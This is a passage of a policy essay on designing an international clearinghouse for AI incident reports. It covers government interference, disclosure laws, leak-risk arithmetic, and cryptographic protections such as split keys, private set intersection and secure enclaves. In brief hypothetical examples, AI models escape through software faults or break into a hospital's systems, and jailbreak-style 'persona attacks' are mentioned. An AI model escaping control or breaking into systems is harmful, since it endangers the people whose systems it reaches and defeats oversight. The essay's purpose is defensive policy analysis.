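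A home state could interfere with a clearinghouse in the same way. Suppose an American lab finds that its model escaped through a fault in common software, and an official asks it to hold the report until federal agencies have repaired their own systems. A delay of a few days might be reasonable, but labs in Paris and Hangzhou would keep running the faulty software in the meantime. Britain noticed that it had been left out because Anthropic announced the model, whereas no public announcement would alert other countries to a withheld incident report.

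Washington is also setting up ways to see such reports first. In June Anthropic promised to tell US agencies quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and to send them its threat reports before publication. It also agreed to take part in a national clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Paul Triolo said each government would need a domestic reporting system before the two could warn each other. Such a system would also let officials decide what not to pass on.

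The institute got its access back within weeks, so the damage was probably small. But although Britain is a close ally and its prime minister had just met Trump, its minister, Narayan, would not promise that the arrangement would last. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A body with Chinese members could count on far less goodwill.

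### Bank records in Virginia

Farrell and Newman's main example of a hub is SWIFT, a Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. It stored its messages in the Netherlands and kept a full backup in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records from SWIFT's American operation. SWIFT handed over large batches of messages, and American analysts searched them for payments to terrorists. The banks' customers did not know about this until the New York Times reported it in June 2006.

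SWIFT had negotiated some limits. Analysts could search only for people with a suspected link to terrorism, an outside auditor checked their work, and SWIFT's staff could watch the searches and stop them. The Treasury said the programme had helped to find terrorists. Belgium's privacy commission nevertheless concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian data protection law. The United States could demand the data even though SWIFT was based in Belgium, because the backup copy was in Virginia.

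SWIFT then built a new data centre in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 it kept messages between European countries in Europe. The Treasury now needed European agreement to keep receiving them. The European Parliament voted down a first deal that February and accepted a revised one in July, under which the EU's police agency, Europol, checks each American request. Moving the data forced the United States to bargain for access but didn't end that access. The revised deal came more than eight years after the first subpoenas. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had also been secretly reading SWIFT traffic. The European Commission accepted American assurances and said it had found no breach of the agreement.

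The United States has used SWIFT to exclude banks as well as to monitor payments. In 2018 it left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened SWIFT with penalties if it kept serving Iranian banks. That November SWIFT, which is based in Europe, followed American policy and suspended several Iranian banks, although the European Union wanted trade with Iran to continue. SWIFT said it had acted to protect the stability of the financial system.

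A clearinghouse could copy SWIFT's remedy and keep no backups in the United States or China from the start. Avoiding American and Chinese cloud companies would be harder.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court in February 2025, after it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. The United States and Israel are not members of the court and reject its authority over their citizens. The order allowed Washington to freeze the American assets of named officials and forbade Americans to give them money, goods or services. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor, first, and by the end of the year it had sanctioned 11 court officials, eight of them judges.

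In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in touch with it throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". These accounts are partly compatible, since Khan could lose his account while everyone else kept theirs, but who cut him off remains in dispute. Microsoft may have done it, or the court may have removed him itself to protect the service for the rest of its staff. The second possibility is more worrying for a clearinghouse, because the court would have carried out the sanctions on its attacker's behalf.

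That October the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. The court had suffered two cyberattacks since 2023, so it had to change software while defending its network. The change would not help its judges in their private lives. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Some non-American banks had closed accounts too, because they feared being punished themselves. Guillou lives in the Netherlands, the court's host, which supports the court but cannot order Visa to process a payment.

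The sanctions do not seem to have changed the court's decisions in the Israeli case. On 15 December 2025 its appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation, and three days later the United States sanctioned two of the judges in the majority. It is much harder to know whether prosecutors have quietly avoided opening other cases. American courts have limited the sanctions order. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing it against two human rights advocates who worked with the prosecutor, finding that it probably violated their right to free speech.

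Russia has also attacked the ICC. It put Khan on its wanted list after the ICC issued the warrant for Vladimir Putin, and in December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan in his absence to 15 years in prison. These measures have little effect on officials who stay out of Russia, because the ICC does not depend on Russian banks or software. The United States had more leverage because it controlled services the ICC used every day.

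A clearinghouse would probably not do anything as provocative as seeking a prime minister's arrest, and sanctions on the whole organisation seem unlikely while American labs benefit from its warnings. It is easier to imagine the United States sanctioning one official, such as a Chinese deputy director. American labs would then have to ask the Treasury whether filing a report counted as providing that person with a service. Wilful violations can carry up to 20 years in prison, so the labs' lawyers would probably advise them to stop filing until the Treasury answered, which could take months.

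### What Chinese law demands of a lab

Labs also owe information to their own governments. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a security vulnerability in its network product must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rules also forbid giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. The rules cover software and hardware, and it is unsettled whether a trick that gets a chatbot past its refusals counts as a vulnerability. A flaw in the server software around a model almost certainly would. A Chinese lab that found such a flaw in a Chinese supplier's product might break the law by describing it to a clearinghouse in Geneva before the repair was public.

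The ministry has shown that it cares who learns of a flaw first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe hole in Log4j, a free program used in a vast number of products, and told the foundation that maintains it, as security researchers are supposed to do. In December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the hole to the ministry as well. Other Chinese companies probably learned from this to report flaws to the ministry promptly.

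It is less certain whether Chinese intelligence uses these reports for hacking. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown flaws. In a 2023 paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports with other bodies, including one linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They showed that hackers could get the information, but nobody has publicly matched a particular attack to a particular report.

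Microsoft has had to decide how much to tell companies that work under these rules. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it publishes the repairs, so that they can update their products. In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, the document-sharing software through which intruders had entered the UN's European offices six years earlier. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. The first attempts came on 7 July, the day before Microsoft published its repairs and about two weeks after companies in the program had begun to receive details.

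The timing suggested a leak, and Microsoft investigated its partners but did not publicly name a culprit. Other people had known about the flaws, because a researcher had demonstrated them at a hacking contest in Berlin that May. Suspicion was still understandable, because Microsoft had expelled a Chinese partner in 2012 for leaking similar material. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to companies in countries, including China, that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those companies now get a general written description when the fix is released.

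Microsoft could do this because it owns the programme. An international clearinghouse that sent American labs the full technical warning and Chinese labs a summary would struggle to keep China as a member. If it sent the full warning to both, it would have to assume that Chinese ministries could read it within two days.

China's 2017 intelligence law would apply to labs as well as clearinghouse staff. Chinese officials deny that it requires companies to gather data abroad for the state. The denial is hard to test because Chinese companies do not publicly contest such demands and no independent court publishes rulings on them.

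### What American law demands of a lab

In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled that the law then in force did not cover data stored abroad. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they keep it. Data stored in Zurich with an American company is therefore still within reach of American courts. To read the contents of messages, investigators generally need a warrant from a judge, based on evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the court to cancel an order that conflicts with the law of certain partner countries.

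Foreign intelligence collection faces fewer checks. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government make American communications companies help it monitor foreigners outside the United States. Congress created this power in 2008 and has to renew it every few years. A special court approves the general categories and procedures, but no judge approves each target. In 2014 the Washington Post published a classified 2010 list of subjects the NSA could collect intelligence on under this power. It included the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The list shows what the court had permitted rather than what the NSA collected, but an AI clearinghouse would be a similar kind of subject.

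The US government can also require information directly from labs. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American agencies do not always share what they learn. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only after losing control of its attack tool, which hackers then used in the WannaCry attack of May 2017.

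Companies have more room to resist in the United States than in China. Microsoft fought its warrant in open court for more than four years, and Anthropic publicly disputed the June 2026 order while obeying it. But American legal protections help Americans most. Section 702 lets the U.S. government monitor foreigners abroad without individual warrants, such as a Chinese engineer who emails a clearinghouse analyst in Geneva through an American provider. Her employer may care less about the difference between the two legal systems than about both governments' ability to obtain the message.

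American export rules treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same office in California. Most incident reports would contain nothing that the rules cover today, but the June order showed how quickly the government can extend them to a new model. An American lab might then need a licence before a Chinese analyst at the clearinghouse could read its report. Chinese rules on vulnerabilities could also stop a Chinese lab from sending the analyst anything useful. Both governments would have to write exemptions into their own law before the first detailed report arrived, and either could later withdraw them.

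## When is it still worth sharing information that may leak?

Even with those exemptions, a lab that files a report has to accept that the report might leak. Governments faced the same problem long before AI. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call it the "disclosure dilemma" in *Secrets in Global Governance*. A state or company has information that would help enforce an international rule, but making it public would let others adjust in ways that hurt whoever revealed it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Bosnian Serbs then destroyed the graves and scattered the evidence.

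Trade secrets create the same problem. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union its shipyards' input costs because competitors might use them. The EU could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a subsidy. A lab that withheld its logs to protect trade secrets would look just as suspicious.

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an organisation that takes in the sensitive details, checks them and publishes only its conclusions. They compare it to a bank vault, and they found that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for keeping such information confidential. Their theory predicts that members will share more with an organisation that protects their information better.

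### The evidence from the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency used to check mainly what its members declared. In the early 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, it began accepting intelligence from members about other members, according to a book review in Ethics & International Affairs (*Briefly Noted*, 2021). The agency later called its approach "information-driven safeguards" to signal that it would search many sources for undeclared activity (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

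*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) compares the periods before and after the agency got better at protecting intelligence. Governments shared more afterwards, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The study uses new data on when governments gave the agency intelligence, and examines every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. Its sources, recorded in the article's replication data, include declassified CIA files and papers from the US National Archives.

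The timing makes it hard to credit the improved protection alone. Carnegie and Carson think the end of the Cold War made the reform politically possible, but it could also have made governments more willing to share even without better protection. The shock of finding Iraq's programme could have had the same effect. A fall in suspected facilities may mean that countries built fewer or that they hid them better.

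The pattern of sharing is more persuasive. The United States gave the agency the most intelligence, and according to the review this led the agency to scrutinize Iran more closely than Pakistan, an American ally. Self-interested sharing would explain that difference, but a general improvement in relations wouldn't. The comparison is imperfect, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has fewer rights to inspect there.

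The United States helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but at first withheld intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect such material, American intelligence helped it indict Slobodan Milošević in 1999. NATO was bombing Yugoslavia by then, so the new rules were probably not the only reason the United States helped.

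Carnegie and Carson conclude from interviews with officials that the organisations they studied rarely leaked sensitive information, because governments usually give it to a short list of vetted staff in a small, specialised office. But officials can only report the leaks they know about. The book came out in 2020, two years before the press reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the early 2000s. Governments had kept sharing with the agency in the meantime, since their willingness to share depends on how secure it seems. A clearinghouse could likewise receive detailed reports for years while a spy read them, then lose its contributors' trust within a week if the spying became known.

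One official interviewed said that members expected a few states known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's systems. The members used them anyway, because the systems still kept almost everyone else out.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Sharing can be worthwhile without perfect secrecy. A simple rule is to share if the benefit, B, exceeds the probability of a leak, p, times the loss it would cause, L.

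The chance of a leak rises with the number of parties that can read the information. If each of n parties independently has a probability q of leaking it in a given year, the chance that all of them keep it secret that year is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is p = 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table assumes that q is 2 percent, B is 10 and L is 50.

| Parties | Chance of a leak within a year | Expected loss | Benefit minus expected loss |
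| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0 | +8.0 |
| 10 | 18% | 9.1 | +0.9 |
| 11 | 19.9% | 9.96 | +0.04 |
| 12 | 21.5% | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| 29 | 44% | 22.2 | −12.2 |

Sharing is worthwhile with up to 11 parties. With 29, the number of countries that signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in July, the expected loss is more than twice the benefit. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable leak rate for any international organisation. The limit would be 22 parties if q were 1 percent and 5 if it were 4 percent.

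The formula also covers exactly one year, but some information stops being sensitive much sooner. If 29 parties receive a warning about a fault that the developer repairs within 30 days, the chance of a leak before the repair is about 5 percent, and sharing is clearly worthwhile. An engineer's name stays sensitive for much longer. If only ten parties hold it for five years, the chance of a leak is 64 percent.

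The loss should include only the harm that sharing adds, since the same information may leak from the lab itself. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and insiders. If there is a 30 percent chance that the information will leak from the lab anyway, sharing does extra harm only in the other 70 percent of cases, and the limit rises from 11 parties to 16.

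The limit of 11 members applies only if extra members add no benefit. They can add some, because a warning is worth more when it reaches more labs with the same fault. In the example, adding a member raises the expected loss by at most 1 (2 percent of 50), so a new member is worth including if sharing with it adds a benefit of more than 1.

The formula assumes that parties leak independently, which is doubtful because they would probably all read the files through one system. Suppose hackers have a 10 percent chance each year of breaking into that system, on top of the 2 percent risk from each party. Sharing is then worthwhile with at most five parties. If the system's own risk is 20 percent, sharing isn't worthwhile even with one. A break-in could also expose every file at once, so a clearinghouse might go ten years without a leak and then lose 300 reports in one night. Shared weaknesses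 can also make the formula overstate the risk. If three ministries use the same insecure email provider, the second and third add less risk than the formula suggests.

Encryption could lower p, and removing details from a report could lower L, but neither would change who bears the loss. The lab that files a report suffers most of the harm if it leaks, while much of the benefit goes to other labs and their users. Sharing a report can therefore be well worth the risk overall but not for the lab that has to file it.

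### The reports that never arrive

A lab that follows the rule but counts only its own benefit as B files a report only if L is less than B divided by p. As trust in the clearinghouse falls, labs raise their estimate of p, and they first stop filing the reports that would do the most damage in the wrong hands.

In an invented example, labs have 100 incidents a year, and filing a report brings the lab 10 units of benefit. A leak would do the lab 5 units of harm for each of the 80 minor incidents, 40 for each of the 15 moderate ones and 150 for each of the five worst. If labs put the chance of a leak at 5 percent, they file all 100 reports. At 20 percent they file all but the five worst, and at 50 percent they file only the 80 minor ones.

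The drop from 100 reports to 95 would be easy to miss, but the clearinghouse would have lost the reports of all the worst incidents. Its annual report would show slightly fewer incidents and no serious accidents, which the staff might take as a sign that AI was getting safer. They could check by looking at serious incidents that became public in some other way, such as through a victim, and counting how many the labs had already reported.

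Carnegie and Carson describe another kind of selection. Governments usually keep quiet about information that implicates themselves or their allies, however well an organisation protects secrets, because they gain nothing from revealing it. They can also "turn the spigot" of intelligence on and off to steer the organisation's attention towards their rivals. If Washington passed intelligence about accidents at Chinese labs to a clearinghouse, and Beijing did the same for American labs, every report could be accurate, but the country with the better spies would look safer.

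The IAEA's experience is a limited guide for a clearinghouse, because the governments in that study were informing on other countries, whereas a clearinghouse would mostly ask labs to report on themselves. The study best supports confidential reports about someone else's model, for example from a cloud company that notices an agent attacking its customers.

Trade disputes are closer to a lab's situation, because companies may need to reveal secrets to clear their names. After Brazil complained in 1998 about Canadian aircraft subsidies, Canada held back information that might have helped its case. Carnegie and Carson say confidentiality reforms at the World Trade Organization later made this kind of disclosure more common. A lab wrongly blamed for an outage might similarly show its logs to a clearinghouse that could keep them secret. A lab that had caused the outage would need another reason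 to come forward, such as help with repairs or a legal duty to report.

### Sharing with a rival

When an American lab shares information with a clearinghouse that has Chinese members, some of the loss may be certain. Chinese officials might receive the file legitimately, or obtain it from a Chinese lab within two days under the vulnerability rules. The American lab then has to treat whatever China gains from the file as a certain loss, and add the risk of a further leak to criminals or other governments.

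One way to avoid this is to keep rivals out. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, in facilities with extensive security controls, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of five phases. That order makes sense for joint development, where a spy among the partners could learn how to build the strongest models, but less sense for warnings about accidents, which reveal less and are useful to rivals' labs too. For oversight, Belfield separately suggests an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, to monitor national regulation. A clearinghouse that excluded China would also lose Chinese reports, and Chinese intelligence could still hack it.

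Others accept leaks in order to avoid a greater danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, and inspectors would at first have physical access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks, along with the loss of America's technological lead. They accept these drawbacks because they think an unrestrained race could end in human extinction, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of that intolerable.

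If the benefit is avoiding extinction, almost any p and L are acceptable. Readers who think extinction is much less likely will want to know how much would leak. The argument applies only partly to a clearinghouse, because it would warn labs about dangers without stopping anyone from building anything. Acton (2014) makes a more modest case from arms control in *International Verification and Intelligence*. He accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for the agencies that provide it and the organisation that receives it, but considers it critical to effective verification.

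A middle position is to keep talking to China but avoid the most sensitive subjects. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests it may be safer to stay away from technical cooperation and discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and RAND suggests this experience could help the United States design its own reporting system without either country handing over actual reports.

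RAND also points out that safety information can be risky even if nobody steals it. American officials refused to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan partly because they feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep its arsenal closer to launch. Likewise, China might use AI in weapons sooner if the AI were more reliable. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but RAND thinks a lead of even a few months could matter.

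These positions differ most over how much Americans gain when a Chinese lab avoids an accident. The gain could be large if the accident involves an agent that can reach the internet. If labs in both countries run the same faulty software, a warning to a lab in Hangzhou might stop its agent from breaking into a hospital's computers in Ohio. The case for sharing is much weaker if the accident would affect only the lab's own test servers.

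### A government channel or a public registry

The US and China could use their planned channel for AI incidents instead of building a central store of sensitive information. The channel would involve only two governments and need not store much. If each had a 2 percent risk of leaking, the chance of a leak would be about 4 percent. But the channel would have no direct way to warn a lab in Paris. Carnegie and Carson note a similar limit on sharing a secret only with friendly governments, since the few that can be trusted with it often can't solve the problem alone.

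Leaving out the sensitive details would make the messages less convincing. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would want to show that it was an accident. The best evidence would be the lab's logs, but these would also reveal how the lab's defences work. Without them, Beijing would have only Washington's word, and Washington would deny a deliberate attack even if there had been one. A trusted third party could check Washington's account against the logs, but holding them would make it a prime target for spies.

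With a public registry, p is 1, so a lab would file only when the benefit exceeded the full loss from publication. In the example with 100 incidents, the registry would receive the 80 minor reports, the same ones that labs would give a clearinghouse they expected to leak half the time. That clearinghouse would cost far more to protect than the registry and would receive no additional reports.

Publicity itself can also do harm. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violations can weaken an international rule, because governments learn how often others break it and feel more threatened by those who do. A registry listing 40 escaped models might persuade a lab that escapes are normal. On the other hand, outside researchers could check a public registry's gradings, which would make it harder for a government to change them quietly.

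A registry suits old incidents, and a government channel suits emergencies that might start a conflict. Neither would help much if a lab found that several competitors had the same unfixed fault. A public entry would alert attackers and competitors at the same time, and a message to a foreign ministry might take days to reach a company's engineers.

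## Can the data be protected from the clearinghouse itself?

Labs would report more of their serious incidents if a break-in at the clearinghouse exposed less. The easiest way to limit that exposure is to hold less data. Cryptography can also keep some data from the clearinghouse's own staff, but it can't do much to protect a file that an analyst has to read.

### Holding less

In the invented case of the model that got into a Portuguese hospital's booking system, three other labs had the same server fault. To fix it, they would need to know which software passes on the traffic and which setting stops it, but not the hospital's name, the 41 hours, the model's hacking score or the engineer's identity. The clearinghouse could send them a two-line warning and keep the file to itself. The lab could also leave the engineer's name out of its report and give a numbered mailbox for questions, so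 that the clearinghouse would have no name to leak.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists anonymisation, aggregation and access control as ways to share incident details without exposing a company's models. It treats them as work still to be done, not as tested tools.

Deleting reports early also helps. Suppose the clearinghouse receives 300 reports a year. If it keeps them all, a thief who copies the server after five years gets 1,500. If it deletes each report after 60 days and keeps only a paragraph on the cause and the grade, the thief gets about 49 full reports. Deletion helps much less against an intruder who stays in the system, because that intruder can copy each report as it arrives.

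Early deletion makes it harder to study old incidents when a similar one happens. It also makes tampering harder to detect. The World Anti-Doping Agency, for example, caught the changes to Moscow's database only by comparing it with an older copy. As a compromise, the lab could keep the full logs and the clearinghouse could keep a digital fingerprint of them, though the lab might still lose the logs.

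Removing a lab's name gives it limited protection because there are so few frontier labs. If each yes-or-no fact rules out half of the remaining candidates, three facts can identify one of eight labs, while identifying one person among 10 million would take 24.

Suppose the clearinghouse's annual report describes an unreleased model escaping in spring at a lab that rents its computers. Perhaps four of the eight labs were testing unreleased models then, and two of those rent computers. If only one of the two postponed a product in May, a journalist could quickly identify it. Each competitor could also rule itself out, and a government that had ruled out its own three labs by asking them would have only five candidates left.

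Totals can also reveal what individual labs reported. If the clearinghouse has two Chinese members and reports five incidents in China, a lab that filed two of them knows that its competitor filed three. The clearinghouse could publish totals only when they cover enough labs, and could describe types of fault rather than particular events. Its reports would then be vaguer and sometimes later, and these measures would not hide a lab's identity if the incident had already been in the news.

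### Splitting the key

Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key, so the clearinghouse has to protect the key. If its head holds the only copy, a government could get the key by coercing that one person. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) shows how to divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of them restore it and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. It gives the example of eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 locks and 252 keys each.

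Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. A computer key is just a long number, and the method works the same way with a short one. To split the number 7 among three custodians so that any two can restore it:

1. Choose a prime number larger than the secret and the number of custodians, here 11. Do all the arithmetic as on a clock with 11 hours, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.
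2. Choose a random number, here 3, and use it as the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's value at x = 0.
3. Give each custodian one point on the line. Custodian 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10. Custodian 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2. Custodian 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.
4. Destroy the secret and the line.

When custodians 1 and 3 later meet, they have the values 10 and 5. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the line falls by 5, which on a clock with 11 hours is the same as rising by 6. A rise of 6 over two steps is 3 per step, so the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

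Custodian 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10 on the clock. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so custodian 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share. To require three custodians instead of two, the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

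The shares can also change while the secret stays the same. With a new slope of 5, custodian 1 gets 1 and custodian 3 gets 0. A spy who stole custodian 1's old share and custodian 3's new one would calculate 4 instead of 7. For this reason, Shamir recommended changing the shares often.

The internet's address system already relies on custodians from several countries. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) manages the key used to authenticate the top level of the system, so that computers can detect forged addresses. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to be present before anyone can use the key. The key that unlocks its backups is split into seven shares, any five of which can restore it, and no person or organisation may hold it whole. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share. The officers'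 cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from requiring several officers to be present.

According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, two of the seven people who hold the recovery shares come from the United States, and the others come from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. Neither the Americans nor the Chinese holder could restore the key without help from other countries. However, the equipment and backups are at two sites in Virginia and California, so the US government could still stop the work by closing them.

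A clearinghouse might appoint two American custodians, two Chinese ones and three from other countries. If any three could open the archive, the Americans would need to persuade only one other custodian. If it took six, either pair could block every opening by refusing to take part. Five is the highest threshold that gives neither pair a veto, but the Americans could still open the archive without the Chinese if all three of the others agreed.

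Requiring too many key holders to decrypt the data can be as damaging as a leak. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to read the result. One trustee lost their part, and *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's admission that it could not recover the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result of the rerun, so any two could also secretly read it together.

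A split key protects a file only until someone opens it, and an analyst who has read a report can still pass it on. Reports about unfixed faults would be open most of the time, because the five custodians who hold the key could hardly join a call whenever a lab filed a report, at any hour. A split key suits closed files and the list that matches report numbers to labs, because staff rarely need either.

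For simple totals, though, the clearinghouse doesn't need to open any lab's figure, because shares can be added. Suppose one lab had 7 incidents and splits that number as above, while another had 2 and uses the line 2 + 5x. Custodian 1 receives 10 and 7, which add up to 6 on the clock. Custodian 3 receives 5 and 6, which add up to 0. From these two sums the custodians can recover the total, 9, without learning either lab's figure. In practice the total would need to cover more than two labs, because with only two, each could subtract its own number and learn the other's.

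### Comparing lists without showing them

Two labs might want to know whether they have found the same weakness in their models without sending anything to a clearinghouse. They could use private set intersection, which *Phasing*, by Pinkas, Schneider and colleagues, defines as a way to compare two lists and learn nothing beyond the entries that appear on both. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same vulnerabilities.

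The obvious method, in which each lab turns its entries into digital fingerprints and compares those, does not protect the data when there are few possible entries, as with phone numbers. Decentralized Thoughts' *Private Set Intersection* (2020) explains that one side can calculate the fingerprint of every possible entry and use the results to identify everything on the other side's list. If the labs listed software flaws by their CVE numbers, of which there are several hundred thousand, a laptop could do this in about a second.

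A better method works like two padlocks that the labs can put on in either order. In an example with small numbers, both labs turn the same weakness into the number 4 and keep only remainders after dividing by 23.

- Lab A has a secret number, 3. It calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to Lab B.
- Lab B has a secret number, 5. It raises 18 to the fifth power, which leaves 3.
- Lab B also calculates 4⁵ = 1,024 for its own entry, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to Lab A.
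- Lab A calculates 12³ = 1,728, which leaves 3.

Both results are 3, so the entries match. If Lab B's entry had been 9, its result would have been 6. Real systems use values so long that nobody can work out the secret numbers from the messages.

Lab B can no longer test guesses on its own, because it doesn't know Lab A's secret number. But it can still test them by putting them on its list and running the comparison. According to *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (2022), even versions that protect against cheating cannot prevent this, although certifying the entries in advance can help. If a clearinghouse did the certifying, its staff would have to look at the weaknesses, which the labs were trying to avoid.

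The labs also need to describe a weakness in exactly the same words, or the comparison will miss it. One lab's "role-play trick" might be another's "persona attack". A standard form would solve that but make other labs' entries easier to guess. A form with five questions and ten possible answers to each has 100,000 possible entries. If each lab could enter 50 at a time, a dishonest one would need 2,000 comparisons to try them all, so a limit on the number of comparisons would probably stop it.

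An honest match also carries a risk, because each lab then knows of a working attack on its competitor's model. Labs would probably accept this risk with a competitor that had as much to lose, but a lab with no products on the market, or an intelligence service posing as a lab, would have less to lose. A clearinghouse could still help without holding any list, by checking who takes part, setting the format and counting the comparisons.

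### Processors that hide data from their owner

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides a program and its data from whoever runs the machine. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and signs a statement of which program it has loaded, so outsiders can check the program before sending it data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a version from the American chipmaker AMD that treats the cloud company's control software as an attacker.

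A clearinghouse could run a program that all its members had inspected inside an enclave, which hides data even from system administrators. Labs would send it encrypted reports, and the program would compare each fault with the software that other labs use and send out the warnings. No employee would read the reports. An enclave would have been useful in Geneva in 2019, when hackers took over the accounts of the UN's network administrators.

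Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried an enclave with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model private. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the enclave ran only code that both had approved, and that the test took less than two hours once everything was in place. The partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so the test put no real secrets at risk. Beers and Toner say that the research problems are solved but that using the method on the largest models would take significant engineering work.

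An enclave proves which program is running, but members would still have to inspect the code themselves for flaws and backdoors. An ordinary program would also struggle to judge how serious an incident was. A language model inside the enclave might be able to, but a dishonest lab could word its report to fool the model, and this might go unnoticed because no person would read the report.

In 2025 researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat its enclaves. KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a homemade device that cost less than 50 euros. The attacker needs only brief access to the hardware and leaves no trace. The university gave maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of possible attackers. A team from Purdue University and Georgia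 Tech could extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves on servers that use a newer type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. Intel said a feature of its newer processors offers some extra protection against the Leuven attack, and that users should understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to stop.

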